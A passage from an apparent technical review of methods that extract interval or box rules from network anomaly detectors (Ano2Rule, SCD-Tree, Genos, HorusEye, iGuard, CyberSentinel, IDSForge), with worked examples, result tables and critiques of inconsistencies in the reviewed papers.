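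The row for a single box has the same contradiction. The box around all the normal records contains every leaf's box, and the search can only enlarge it. This box should therefore accept at least as many attacks as the leaf boxes do, yet its fidelity on TON-IoT is 0.9784.

The appendix to the 2023 paper does not discuss this result. In the 2026 version, Li and colleagues show it again, as a bar labelled 6.47%, and give the same formula for the rule without reconciling the two. Either the program differs from the published algorithm, or something went wrong in this run. Li and colleagues have released their code, so others could repeat the experiment to find out. In *Dissect Black Box*, Zhang, Li and colleagues report a similar result for a related method, in which adding a boundary stage raised the TPR for an autoencoder from 0.81 to 0.94, although their stage calculates its limits differently.

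On CIC-IDS2017, the search raises fidelity from 0.965 to 0.986. This is consistent with the formula, and it would happen if some normal test records fell just outside the original boxes but inside the extended ones. On this evidence, the search mainly prevents false alarms.

The tree contributes even less. A single box with the search comes within 1.2 points of the complete method on CIC-IDS2017 and within 0.6 points on TON-IoT. Most attacks in these datasets probably fall outside the whole range of normal traffic on at least one feature, so the space between the modes hardly matters. An attack that imitates a mixture of two services could reveal a larger difference between the single box and the tree, but the ablation does not isolate such cases.

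A test of the method's settings supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues varied ε from 10 to 150, and fidelity stayed above 0.999. Two probabilities cannot differ by as much as 10, so either the scores were on another scale or the tree never split and the single box was enough.

### What the 2026 version adds

Li and colleagues revised the proof that dividing the problem among the leaves is sound. The revised proof shows that the smallest possible errors in the separate modes add up to roughly the smallest possible error overall, provided that the modes hardly overlap. A simpler argument for the tree's leaves is that each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the total number of disagreements with the detector is the sum of the disagreements in the leaves. Neither argument guarantees that the search will find the best rule in a leaf, or that the best rule will be good. The earlier diagonal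 band has only one mode, so it satisfies the overlap condition, but a single box still fits it badly.

The 2026 version also uses the rules to explain single alerts. The tree first assigns the flagged input to a leaf. Each feature then gets a weight equal to the distance by which it violates the leaf's limits, or zero if it lies within them. Suppose the rule for web traffic requires a mean packet size between 460 and 740 bytes and a duration between 2 and 10 seconds. A flow with a mean packet size of 770 bytes and a duration of 1 second gets a weight of 30 for size and 1 for duration. Dividing each violation by the width of its interval gives 0.11 for size and 0.125 for duration, so duration ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on how the features are scaled. *Genos* uses the same weights but normalises all the features first.

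For an input that the rules accept, the weight of a feature is 1 divided by the width of its interval, so the features with the tightest limits count most. Li and colleagues tested these weights by setting the top-ranked features of normal records to zero and counting how many records the detector then flagged. On TON-IoT, zeroing fewer than five features made the detector flag every record, while LIME's ranking required more. On some other datasets, the two methods performed about equally. The test favours these weights, since setting a feature with a narrow range to zero often moves it far outside that range.

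The rules can also provide counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would make a flagged input normal. For every rule, the method moves each violating feature inside its limit by 5% of the interval's width. It then chooses the rule with the lowest score, which is half the total distance moved plus half the number of features changed.

Suppose all features run from 0 to 1. One rule would require moving two features by a total of 0.19, for a penalty of 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 2 ≈ 1.1. Another would require moving a single feature by 0.5, for a penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The method chooses the second rule because its penalty is lower, even though the change is much larger. On this scale, the number of changed features nearly always determines which rule the method chooses.

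Li and colleagues compared these counterfactuals with those from DiCE, a widely used generator, on two datasets. They report that their method found a valid change for more of the flagged inputs and made smaller changes. On CIC-IDS2017, the detector accepted all the counterfactuals from both methods. An accepted counterfactual may still be impossible in practice, because changing features separately can produce a flow whose mean packet size is larger than its maximum. Attackers could also use a realistic counterfactual to avoid detection.

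Some of the new examples of explained alerts are faulty. For a cross-site scripting attack, in which an attacker plants a malicious script in a web page, Li and colleagues list three conditions for normal traffic that the attack supposedly violated. One limits packet-size variance to at most 107,333.64, but the attack's variance was only 87,446.91. In the other two, the attack's value equals the permitted maximum. By the published figures, the attack satisfies all three conditions, so they don't explain the alert.

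The results for the first three datasets are the same as in 2023. The new dataset, CIC-IoT, was more difficult. It contains traffic from internet-connected devices, described by 47 features.

| Detector | Fidelity | Robustness | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.927 | 0.999 | 0.817 | 0.928 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.931 | 0.993 | 0.777 | 0.946 |
| One-class SVM | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.886 | 0.986 |
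| Isolation forest | 0.888 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.832 |

On CIC-IoT, only the rules for the one-class SVM have a fidelity above 0.95, although Li and colleagues write that fidelity exceeds this level on all the datasets. The rules for the variational autoencoder miss more than a fifth of the attacks, and two of the older tree-based extractors match that detector more closely. The detectors were somewhat weaker on this dataset, with AUCs from 0.896 to 0.986, so they may miss some of these attacks too. But the lower fidelity shows that the boxes also follow the detectors' boundaries less closely here than on TON-IoT.

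## A curved boundary estimate turned into intervals: SCD-Tree

Ano2Rule searches for the boundary of normal data by querying the detector outside the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also led the work on Ano2Rule, replaced this search with a statistical model fitted to the training records. Their Segmentation Clustering Decision Tree (SCD-Tree) splits the records by the detector's scores, much as IC-Tree does. Gaussian Boundary Delineation then fits a Gaussian process in each leaf and uses it to set an interval for every feature.

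### What a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown curve from a few known points, on the assumption that similar inputs have similar values. Zhang and colleagues measure similarity with the same RBF kernel as the one-class support vector machine, here written as

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2l²).

Here σ² sets the overall scale. The length-scale l is roughly how far the input has to move before the curve can change much, according to *Regression*, a textbook chapter on the method. For a new input x\*, the process predicts a mean and a variance:

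μ(x\*) = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

The matrix K holds the similarities between all pairs of known points, and the vector k holds the similarities between x\* and each known point. The vector y holds the known values, σₙ² is the amount of noise in them, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the known values. The variance is the uncertainty before seeing any data, minus the amount by which the known points reduce it. It depends only on where the known points lie, not on their values y.

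Gaussian Boundary Delineation labels each training record 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if the detector flags it, and uses these labels as the known values for a Gaussian process. It treats an input as normal if the predicted mean is above a limit θ and the predicted standard deviation is below a limit ε.

In an invented example, three packets have sizes of 500, 600 and 700 bytes, with l = 100, σ² = 1 and no noise. The similarity is 0.607 between neighbouring packets and 0.135 between the outer two. If the detector accepts all three, the formula gives them weights of 0.985, −0.195 and 0.985. An 800-byte packet has similarities of 0.011, 0.135 and 0.607 to the three, so its predicted mean is 0.985 × 0.011 − 0.195 × 0.135 + 0.985 × 0.607 ≈ 0.58.

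| Packet size (bytes) | Mean if the detector accepts all three | Mean if it flags the 700-byte packet | Variance in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 650 | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 700 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 750 | 0.85 | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| 800 | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.52 |
| 900 | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.97 |

With θ = 0.5 and no limit on the standard deviation, the process accepts packets from 386 to 814 bytes if all three labels are 1. If the detector flags the 700-byte packet, the upper limit drops to 652.

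### A limit set by the kernel

A Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0 predicts a mean close to 0 far from its training data, whatever the training labels are. Kemmler, Rodner and Denzler, in *One-Class Classification with Gaussian Processes*, used this property to build an anomaly detector from normal examples alone. They labelled every example 1 and took a low mean or a high variance as a sign of an anomaly. On 101 categories of photographs, with 15 training images each, the variance gave an average AUC of 0.766 with colour features and the mean gave 0.736.

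Gaussian Boundary Delineation therefore amounts to a second anomaly detector if the neural one flags nothing in a leaf. In the packet example, the upper limit is 755 bytes for a length-scale of 50, 814 for 100 and 981 for 200. For a given length-scale, the limit would be the same whether the neural detector starts to flag packets at 710 bytes or at 5,000. The pseudo-code generates samples beyond the training data, but it scores them with the Gaussian process and never sends them to the neural detector.

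High fidelity is still possible, since both models learn from the same records and may end up with similar boundaries. But the method cannot detect when they differ. Li and colleagues use thousands of queries per leaf to get this information.

### From a curved region to two numbers per feature

In the main text, Zhang and colleagues define the normal region over all the features together, so it can be round, slanted or crescent-shaped. Suppose a leaf contains three normal records at (0.4, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), and the length-scale is 0.1. The predicted mean is 1 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.37 at (0.4, 0.6), so with θ = 0.5 the point (0.4, 0.6) falls outside the normal region, which is a slanted strip around the diagonal.

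The published rule, however, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Both intervals must include 0.4 to 0.6 to hold the three records, so the rule accepts (0.4, 0.6). The Gaussian process classified this point correctly, but the conversion to intervals lost that result. The conversion also discards the predicted uncertainty, so the rule treats an input just inside a limit as being as normal as one in the middle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that axis-aligned rules cannot follow a curved boundary exactly, and rely on the tree to reduce the problem.

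The formula for the limits is also faulty as printed. It sets the lower limit to the smallest value of μ − σ² over the training records, and the upper limit to the largest value of μ + σ² over the extra samples. These are degrees of normality, not feature values, so in the packet example the formula would give an interval from 1.00 to about 1.16 instead of a range in bytes.

The pseudo-code in the appendix gives a workable version. It fits a separate Gaussian process to each feature, predicts the mean and standard deviation along that feature's axis, and keeps the longest interval that meets the criteria for normality. The slanted region never arises because each process uses only one feature.

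This can fail badly if the tree leaves several modes in one leaf. In the earlier example of seven call-centre hours, the detector flags only hour G, which has 800 calls and 20 operators. Hour E is normal and also has 800 calls, and hour C is normal and also has 20 operators, so on each axis G's label is averaged with a normal hour's label at the same value. With length-scales of 100 calls and 10 operators, a noise variance of 0.1, θ = 0.5 and no limit on the standard deviation, the predicted mean is 0.55 at both 800 calls and 20 operators, so both values pass.

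Each axis has two normal intervals with a gap between them, and the algorithm keeps the longer one. For calls, this is the busy interval, from about 570 to 1,030. For operators, it is the quiet one, up to about 43. The resulting rule accepts hour G and rejects all six normal hours. The tree would usually prevent this by separating quiet and busy hours first, so the intervals depend heavily on that split.

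The Gaussian process still has one advantage over the smallest box around the data, because an isolated point does not stretch its longest interval. If the leaf also contained a single accepted packet of 2,000 bytes, the smallest box would extend to 2,000. The predicted mean falls almost to 0 between 814 and 2,000 bytes, so the longest interval would still end at 814. However, any legitimate 2,000-byte packet would then raise a false alarm.

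### The cost of large leaves

Fitting a Gaussian process to n records takes about n³/6 operations and requires a matrix with n² entries. If the tree divides the records equally among k leaves, the total number of operations falls by a factor of k², so the tree both separates the modes and makes the method practical.

Li and colleagues' version of CIC-IDS2017 has 687,565 normal records. If 80% of them are used for training and spread evenly over 22 leaves, each leaf has about 25,000. Each leaf's matrix then takes up 5 gigabytes, and one fit needs about 2.6 trillion operations. A modern server can do this, even for 80 features per leaf. But a tree that splits by score may produce leaves of different sizes. A leaf with 300,000 records would need a matrix of 720 gigabytes in standard double precision, more than the 527 gigabytes of memory on the server that Zhang and colleagues used.

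An operator would then have to fit the process to a sample of the leaf. *Regression* takes a similar shortcut with robot arm data, using an approximation based on 4,096 of the 44,484 training points. In anomaly detection, a sample may omit rare but legitimate records near the edge of normal behaviour, making the intervals too narrow.

Zhang and colleagues report training times of 0.034 milliseconds with five features and 0.350 with 30. They call the increase almost linear, although the time grows tenfold while the number of features grows sixfold. The times are far too short for a whole dataset of this size, so they may be averages per record. Applying the finished rules takes only comparisons, so the cubic complexity does not affect that step.

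### Results

The main experiments use four datasets: web pages (10 features), TON-IoT (30), KDD Cup 99 (41) and CIC-IDS (80). The four detectors are the same types used to test Ano2Rule. Zhang and colleagues write that they also evaluated two more advanced detectors, a variational recurrent autoencoder and DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture, but they give no results for either.

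The table shows the results on CIC-IDS. The last column comes from the appendix, which reports the TPR again under the name "recall".

| Detector | Fidelity | Robustness | TPR | TNR | TPR in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.943 | 0.988 | 0.936 | 0.994 | 0.936 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.945 | 0.898 | 0.915 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| One-class SVM | 0.970 | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.967 |
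| Isolation forest | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.968 |

On the other three datasets, the rules for the variational autoencoder have a fidelity of at least 0.991. For web pages, fidelity is 0.998 even though the rules miss about a tenth of the malicious pages, because only 2% of the pages are malicious.

Robustness here is the share of inputs whose classification by the rules stays the same after a small change to the input, regardless of the detector's output. Zhang and colleagues argue that the smooth predictions of a Gaussian process make the rules robust. But the finished rules have sharp cutoffs, so with a limit of 814 bytes, going one byte over is enough to change the classification.

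To measure the effect of the Gaussian process, Zhang and colleagues also ran the method without it.

| Detector | Version | Fidelity | TPR | Normal records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Without Gaussian process | 0.843 | 0.812 | 0.35% |
| Autoencoder | With Gaussian process | 0.943 | 0.936 | 0.63% |
| Variational autoencoder | Without Gaussian process | 0.928 | 0.942 | 0.35% |
| Variational autoencoder | With Gaussian process | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.00% |

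In both cases, the rules catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, which suggests that the Gaussian process mostly tightens the rules. The search in Ano2Rule, by contrast, can only widen its boxes. Zhang and colleagues don't explain what limits the rules have without the Gaussian process, and a rule set that accepted every leaf would flag nothing.

The ablation agrees with the main results for the autoencoder but not for the variational autoencoder, where fidelity is 0.998 in the ablation and 0.945 in the main results, and the TPR is 0.998 and 0.915 respectively. If the lower figures are correct, the Gaussian process raised fidelity by less than two percentage points and reduced the share of attacks caught.

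The appendix supports the higher figures, giving the rules an accuracy of 0.9975. But Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.9251 for the detector. With a fidelity of 0.9978, the rules could be at most 0.0022 more accurate than the detector, or 0.9273, so the two reported accuracies and the fidelity cannot all come from the same detector and test set. The lower fidelity is compatible with the detector's accuracy, but all four scores in that row appear again in the appendix, to the last digit, as the results for a different dataset, CIC-IoT. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

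The improvement from 0.843 to 0.943 for the autoencoder is therefore the better evidence for the Gaussian process, although it comes from one detector on one dataset.

### Rule counts, settings and examples

The rule sets are small enough that an operator could read one in a few minutes. On CIC-IDS, Zhang and colleagues count 22 rules for the autoencoder, 15 for the variational autoencoder and 17 for the isolation forest. The average rule has between three and five conditions on this dataset and the two others for which they give counts.

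These lengths are hard to reconcile with the algorithm, which combines an interval for every feature and so could produce 80 intervals per rule on CIC-IDS. The average length is exactly five in five of the nine cases, so the counts may cover only the conditions on the path through a tree with a maximum depth of five. Alternatively, the program may keep only the most relevant features, as the paper's introduction suggests.

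When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of features from 5 to 30, fidelity tended to rise, while the TPR and TNR stayed high. Raising the number of extra samples from 1 to 12 changed little except robustness. They did not vary the length-scale or θ, which determine how far the intervals extend beyond the training data.

Their theoretical argument for high fidelity does not fill this gap. They assume that the rules have nearly the same TPR and TNR as the detector, and conclude that the two must nearly always agree. But if the detector catches only the first half of the attacks and the rules catch only the second half, they have the same TPR even though they disagree on every attack.

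Some of the example explanations contain impossible values. For a denial-of-service attack, one rule requires more than 124.371 forward packets, but the value listed for the attack is 0.00126. The attack's three values match those in an example that Li and colleagues published in 2023, where 0.00126 was the duration of the connection, so the feature names were probably mixed up. For a ransomware attack, the shortest gap between packets is 0.37 and the longest is 0.1, which is possible only if the two features are on different scales. Zhang and colleagues did not test the explanations with security specialists, and they recommend such tests for future work.

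## Box rules inside network switches: Genos, HorusEye and iGuard

A link running at 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 million packets a second if the average packet is 1,000 bytes. Autoencoders on ordinary hardware are too slow for this. In *HorusEye*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) measured 1,575 packets a second for a Python version of *Kitsune* and 1.1 million for a lighter autoencoder on a graphics card. A programmable switch can handle the full rate, but only because it does very little computation on each packet. Several groups have therefore converted anomaly detectors into box rules mainly to run them at this speed, with readability as a secondary benefit.

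### What a switch can do with a rule

A switch has a control plane, which is an ordinary processor, and a data plane, which is the chip that forwards packets. The chip passes each packet through about a dozen stages. Each stage compares values with table entries and takes a simple action, such as dropping the packet or increasing a counter. According to *CyberSentinel* (Mittal, 2024), the chip cannot multiply, divide, do floating-point arithmetic or run loops of variable length. A neural network of ordinary size needs thousands of multiplications per input, but a box needs only comparisons, so it can be a table entry.

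Memory limits the number of entries. The chip has on the order of 100 megabytes of fast memory (SRAM) and a smaller amount of TCAM, which compares a value with all its entries at once. Each bit in a TCAM entry is 0, 1 or x, where x matches either. A single interval may need several entries. For example, the range from 1 to 6 in three-bit numbers takes four: 001, 01x, 10x and 110. A box with two such intervals takes 16, so designers usually encode the features more compactly first.

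The chip also cannot divide total bytes by the number of packets to get a mean packet size. *Genos* instead compares the total bytes with the limit on the mean multiplied by the packet count. If the limit is 600 bytes, a flow of 10 packets passes when its total is at most 6,000 bytes, and a flow of 11 passes when its total is at most 6,600. The control plane calculates these products in advance for every possible packet count. The comparison is exact, but one rule can need a separate entry for each packet count. With flows cut off at 120 packets, 29 rules could take up to 3,480 entries.

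CyberSentinel instead approximates the division by subtracting rounded-down logarithms. For 1,500 bytes in ten packets, the base-2 logarithms round down to 10 and 3, so the estimated mean is 2⁷ = 128 bytes instead of 150. A rule with a limit of 140 bytes would give the wrong answer. In Mittal's test, the approximation reduced the TPR by 0.6% and the TNR by 0.8%.

### Genos: boxes taken directly from the detector

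*Genos* can convert any detector that produces a score. Like Ano2Rule, it splits the normal records by score and searches for the boundary around each leaf. It then compiles the boxes into a switch table written in P4, a language for programming switches. Most entries accept traffic, and the switch flags any flow that matches none of them.

The paper reports a fidelity of 97.79% and a detection accuracy of 98.80%. Both figures probably come from experiments by Li and colleagues in 2023, so they are probably not independent evidence for the method. Those experiments tested the same four types of detector on the same two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and TON-IoT. The eight fidelity scores average 97.8%, and the eight true positive rates average 98.8%. The "accuracy" therefore seems to be the average share of attacks caught.

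The comparison includes three other extractors: the tree method by Bastani and colleagues, Trustee, and Mousika, which trains a decision tree for switches to imitate a larger model. All three were designed for data with more than one class but had access only to normal traffic, and most caught too few attacks to be useful. This result is weak evidence of how they would compare if an operator had examples of attacks.

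On TON-IoT, *Genos* needed 29 rules for the autoencoder, 27 for the variational autoencoder and 17 each for the other two detectors. The rules caught every attack of all nine types. Two explained alerts suggest why so few rules were enough. One was for a scan of port 139, where the rule required a port above 1882, and the other was for a scan of port 9000, where the rule required a port of at most 1883. The limits on duration and packet count are identical in both, so both alerts probably come from a single rule, which accepts only port 1883. Most normal traffic in this dataset uses that port because it goes to servers for MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices. An attack on any other port would fail that rule, whatever the shape of the detector's boundary.

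On a Tofino switch, the system handled 100 gigabits per second and took about 0.74 microseconds per packet. Its rule set was small, so it used only 0.3% of the TCAM, but it used 52.1% of the arithmetic units, mainly to calculate the 30 features.

### Repairing one region at a time

Operators regularly find false alarms and want to correct them, but retraining a decision tree can change many of its rules at once. In an example from *Genos*, an update involving only 0.24% of the data changed both the tree's structure and its thresholds. The operator would then have to delete and reinstall many switch entries, which could interrupt service.

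*Genos* changes only the affected leaves, in one of two ways. For example, the earlier rule for web traffic covers a mean packet size of 460 to 740 bytes and a duration of 2 to 10 seconds. An operator reports 40 false alarms in this leaf, of which 30 have packets that are too large, and the other 10 also have durations that are too short. The "patching" mode groups the alarms by the limits they violate, then draws a box around each group and searches outward for the detector's boundary. The two boxes become new rules, and the rest of the table stays the same.

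The "excluding" mode is for leaves in which the detector flagged every training record. A boundary search is pointless there, so the program deliberately overrules the detector and accepts the smallest box around these false alarms.

Neither mode clearly handles a false alarm that the detector itself raises in a leaf where it accepts other records. Patching starts from a box around accepted records, so it has no starting point for a group that contains only flagged ones. In the experiments, the false alarm rate still fell steadily as the program used more of the reported alarms, while the TPR hardly changed. Trustee, which had to retrain and extract its tree again, changed more rules and reduced false alarms less.

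### HorusEye: a detector already made of boxes

Dong and colleagues use an isolation forest on the switch, so they don't have to approximate a neural boundary there. To build each tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of the normal records. It picks a feature at random, cuts it at a random point between its lowest and highest values, and repeats this on both parts until each record is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Anomalies usually end up alone after few cuts. If nine packets range from 500 to 600 bytes and one more has 1,500, a random cut between 500 and 1,500 isolates the large packet 90% of the time. The forest flags an input if the input's path has few cuts on average across the trees.

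Every leaf is a box, but boxes from different trees overlap, and no single tree determines the answer. As an invented example, take two trees that judge a burst of packets by its total size and its number of packets:

- Tree 1 first cuts at 700.4 bytes. Larger bursts stop there. It cuts the rest again at 8.6 packets.
- Tree 2 first cuts at 11.2 packets. Longer bursts stop there. It cuts the rest again at 300.7 bytes.

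Drawing all four cuts on one chart produces nine cells. Each cell lies within a single leaf of each tree, so every burst in it has the same average number of cuts. Sizes and packet counts are whole numbers, so rounding the cuts down doesn't move any burst to a different cell.

| Burst size | Up to 8 packets | 9 to 11 packets | 12 packets or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 300 bytes | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
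| 301 to 700 bytes | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 701 bytes or more | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

If the forest flags averages below 1.5, it accepts every cell except the one at the bottom right. The eight accepted cells merge into two rules:

IF size ≤ 700 THEN normal

IF size ≥ 701 AND packets ≤ 11 THEN normal

The two rules omit the cuts at 300 bytes and 8 packets because those cuts never change the forest's output. The rules give the same output as the forest for every possible burst.

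The rules that Dong and colleagues extracted agreed with their forests on 99.46% to 99.68% of inputs, although their proof, which covers the cells and the rounding, implies full agreement. Dong and colleagues do not explain the gap, which may come from the greedy procedure that merges the cells.

The largest forest had 200 trees, each built from 5,000 records. It became 77 boxes for bursts and 3,585 rules that each allow a single port. Together with feature calculation, these used 2.78% of the TCAM and 9.90% of the SRAM. The boxes are also readable. Dong and colleagues sorted the 29 boxes for TCP traffic into four types of camera and sensor behaviour. For example, a burst of two packets totalling 155 to 239 bytes is a signal that keeps a connection open, and a burst of five packets totalling 433 to 460 bytes is a command.

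The method is practical because these boxes use only two features, and a burst has at most 15 packets. The number of cells is the product of the interval counts for each feature, so 13 features with ten cuts each would give 11¹³ cells, or about 35 trillion.

The forest caught 99% of the anomalies but cleared only 76% of the normal traffic, so HorusEye sends the flows it flags to a server, where an autoencoder called Magnifier checks them. This removes most of the autoencoder's work and raises throughput from 2.9 million to 12 million packets a second. Because the autoencoder runs on the server, HorusEye doesn't have to convert the neural boundary into boxes.

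### One tree in place of a forest

A forest can also be converted into a single tree with exactly the same outputs. One way is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path then determines the output of every original tree. In the example, this gives up to nine leaves, but the smallest equivalent tree has three. This smallest tree accepts bursts of up to 700 bytes and splits the rest at 11 packets.

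Finding the smallest tree equivalent to a forest is hard in general, because a fast method would also solve satisfiability, which has no known polynomial-time method. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, such as "feature 1 is high, or feature 2 is low, or feature 5 is high", can all hold together. A small tree can test each condition, and a forest can flag an input only if all of these trees vote to flag it. (If the forest decides by majority, adding trees that always vote "normal" has the same effect.) The smallest equivalent tree is then a single leaf labelled "normal" exactly when the conditions cannot all hold together.

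HorusEye merges its cells greedily, so its 77 boxes may not be the minimum. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) treat compressing a model without changing its behaviour as an optimisation problem. They note that pruning a model is NP-hard in general, but that such problems are often manageable in practice because the best solvers for one major class have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

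### iGuard: an autoencoder shapes the forest

Exact conversion also preserves the forest's mistakes. Mittal, Harikrishnan V. and colleagues (2024), in *iGuard*, compared normal traffic with 15 attacks and found that the numbers of cuts overlapped heavily. No threshold on the average could separate the two well. They therefore use an autoencoder to decide where the trees cut and what their leaves mean:

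1. At each node, generate extra inputs within the node's range, and let the autoencoder label these and the node's training records.
2. Make the cut that best separates the two labels.
3. Stop when one label is less than 1% as common as the other, when at most one training record is left, or at a maximum depth.
4. For each leaf, average the autoencoder's reconstruction error over the training records and some new made-up inputs. Label the leaf malicious if the average exceeds the autoencoder's threshold.
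5. Classify each input by a majority vote of the trees, then cut and merge their boxes as in HorusEye.

The made-up inputs in the first step provide the second class that normal training data lack. The average in the fourth step can misrepresent a leaf. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and a leaf contains 95 inputs with an error of 0.02 and five with an error of 3. The average is 0.169, so the whole leaf counts as malicious, although the autoencoder classifies 95% of its inputs as normal. Labelling each leaf with the class the autoencoder assigns to most of its inputs would give higher fidelity.

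The boxes gave the same result as the finished forest on 99.2% to 99.6% of inputs. On the switch, they improved the macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for normal and malicious traffic) by between 5% and 48.3% over an ordinary isolation forest. They also used slightly less TCAM, 13.34% compared with 16.47%. The switch ran at 39.6 gigabits per second on a 40-gigabit link without running an autoencoder.

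iGuard takes longer to train than a forest that chooses cuts at random, because it has to compare possible cuts. The switch can calculate only 13 of the flow features, so iGuard generally performs worse there than on an ordinary processor. Flow features are unreliable for the first few packets, so a second forest judges those packets by details such as port and packet length. Mittal and colleagues do not report the number of rules or explain how they handle the product of intervals across 13 features.

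The size of the improvement is uncertain for two reasons. First, Mittal and colleagues chose the settings for each attack using a validation set that contained 20% of that attack. An operator facing an unknown attack could not do this. The ordinary forest had the same advantage, so the comparison may be fair, but both sets of scores are probably optimistic.

The second is that the ordinary forest performed surprisingly badly. In seven of eight tests with disguised, slowed or poisoned attacks, its AUC was below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Dong and colleagues found that their forest caught nearly all slowed floods. The two groups used different features and test sets, so part of iGuard's advantage may come from a weak baseline.

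iGuard's own results were weakest when the training data contained attacks. With records of the Mirai attack making up 10% of the training data, its macro F1 was 65%. The area under its precision-recall curve, which falls when many alerts are false, was only 30%.

### CyberSentinel and the source of the loss

CyberSentinel also uses Magnifier to label the leaves, but keeps the cuts random. It flags an input only if both the relabelled forest and the original one do. This removes many false alarms, but the combination also misses any attack that the original forest misses.

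Mittal measured agreement at both steps of the conversion, which makes it possible to see where the answers change.

| Step | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest to boxes, HorusEye | 99.46–99.68% |
| Relabelled forest to boxes, iGuard | 99.2–99.6% |
| Relabelled forest to boxes, CyberSentinel | above 99.4% |
| Autoencoder to relabelled forest, CyberSentinel | about 95% |

Converting a forest into boxes loses less than 1%, and in principle nothing. Converting the autoencoder into a forest loses about 5% with 100 trees, and using more than 150 trees helps little. This second conversion approximates a curved or slanted boundary with a staircase, which causes errors in the leaves that the boundary crosses. iGuard's guided cuts should make such leaves rarer, but Mittal and colleagues do not report how often their forest agrees with the autoencoder.

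The 95% figure comes from a test in which attacks made up a quarter of the traffic. Agreement is also a poor measure of performance at the very low false alarm rates that operators need. The next table shows the share of attacks caught by HorusEye and by two versions of CyberSentinel. The eight-feature version runs on a switch, and the 21-feature version is a Python simulation.

| Attack | HorusEye | CyberSentinel, 8 features | CyberSentinel, 21 features |
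|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic flagged | at most 0.005% | at most 0.2% | at most 0.005% |
| HTTP flood | 28.5% | 28.7% | 29.3% |
| Service scan | 33.4% | 33.7% | 34.8% |
| Data theft | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Keylogging | 52.7% | 52.7% | 53.3% |
| UDP flood | 96.5% | 96.6% | 97.3% |

The switch version catches as many attacks as HorusEye only if it may raise 40 times as many false alarms. For a million normal packets, that is up to 2,000 instead of 50. (Across all ten public attacks, the shares differ by at most 0.4 percentage points, a remarkably close match for two such different systems, which Mittal does not explain.)

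All the systems miss most of the HTTP flood, including Magnifier, which catches 23.5% at the strictest limit. Dong and colleagues point out that this attack consists of genuine web requests, which look like ordinary traffic from some cameras. More accurate boxes would not help, because the autoencoder's boundary does not separate the flood from that traffic.

With 21 features, the relabelled forest detects an average of 61.9% of the public attacks, compared with 60.0% for Magnifier at the same false alarm rate. Replacing the curved boundary with a forest therefore did not reduce detection on these attacks. The extra false alarms appeared when the switch's limits reduced the number of features from 21 to eight.

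## A network trained to output boxes: IDSForge

The extractors described so far approximate an existing detector, which changes some of its decisions. In CyberSentinel, replacing the autoencoder with a forest changed about 5% of them. In IDSForge, Fu and colleagues avoid these changes by training a neural network to output the boxes directly. The network learns only from normal traffic and maps each flow to a box. The union of these boxes is the detector, which runs without the network and needs no anomaly score or threshold.

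Fu and colleagues chose boxes after comparing six kinds of model on eight features from CIC-IDS2017. A decision tree reached an F1 score of 99.4%, a nearest-neighbour method 98.1% and a transformer network 96.3%, while two linear models scored below 85%. All six models learned from labelled attacks, so the comparison shows that boxes can separate normal traffic from attacks in this dataset, but not that a network can find those boxes from normal traffic alone.

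### From a flow to a box

The network is an autoencoder whose middle layer holds a lower and an upper limit for every input feature. The encoder outputs the lower limit and adds a squared number to get the upper one, so the upper limit can never be below the lower. In the earlier example, a flow with a mean packet length of 512 bytes and 14 forward packets becomes the box from 430 to 610 bytes and from 9 to 22 packets.

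A small additional network, the mask, gives each feature a value between 0 and 1. Features with a mask value below 0.5 are left out of the rule. These values depend on the flow, so two rules can use different features.

During training, the decoder receives a random point from the box and has to return the original flow. The program draws a number ε from a standard normal distribution and computes

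z = l + Φ(ε)(u − l),

where l and u are the limits and Φ(ε) is the share of the normal distribution below ε. This share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so z is equally likely to fall anywhere between the limits. For ε = 1, the share is 0.84 and the sampled length is about 581 bytes, which the decoder has to turn back into 512. The wider the box, the less the sampled point reveals about the flow. The randomness therefore does the job of the narrow layer in an ordinary autoencoder.

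### Five losses that shape the box

Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | Weight | What it measures | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.20 | Squared difference between the flow and the decoder's output | Limits that lose touch with the flow |
| Distribution | 0.243 | −ln(width), added up over the features | Boxes that shrink to a single flow |
| Density | 0.378 | Volume divided by the number of normal flows inside | Boxes that are mostly empty |
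| Interval | 0.045 | Width, and distance from the flow to each limit | Limits that swing between collapse and explosion |
| Entropy | 0.041 | Unevenness of the margins around the flow | Slack concentrated on a few features |

The distribution loss widens a box and the density loss tightens it. To see how they interact, suppose packet length runs from 0 to 1,500 bytes and packet count from 0 to 100. With both features scaled to between 0 and 1, the example box has widths of 0.12 and 0.13 and a volume of 0.0156. The table varies only the interval for packet length.

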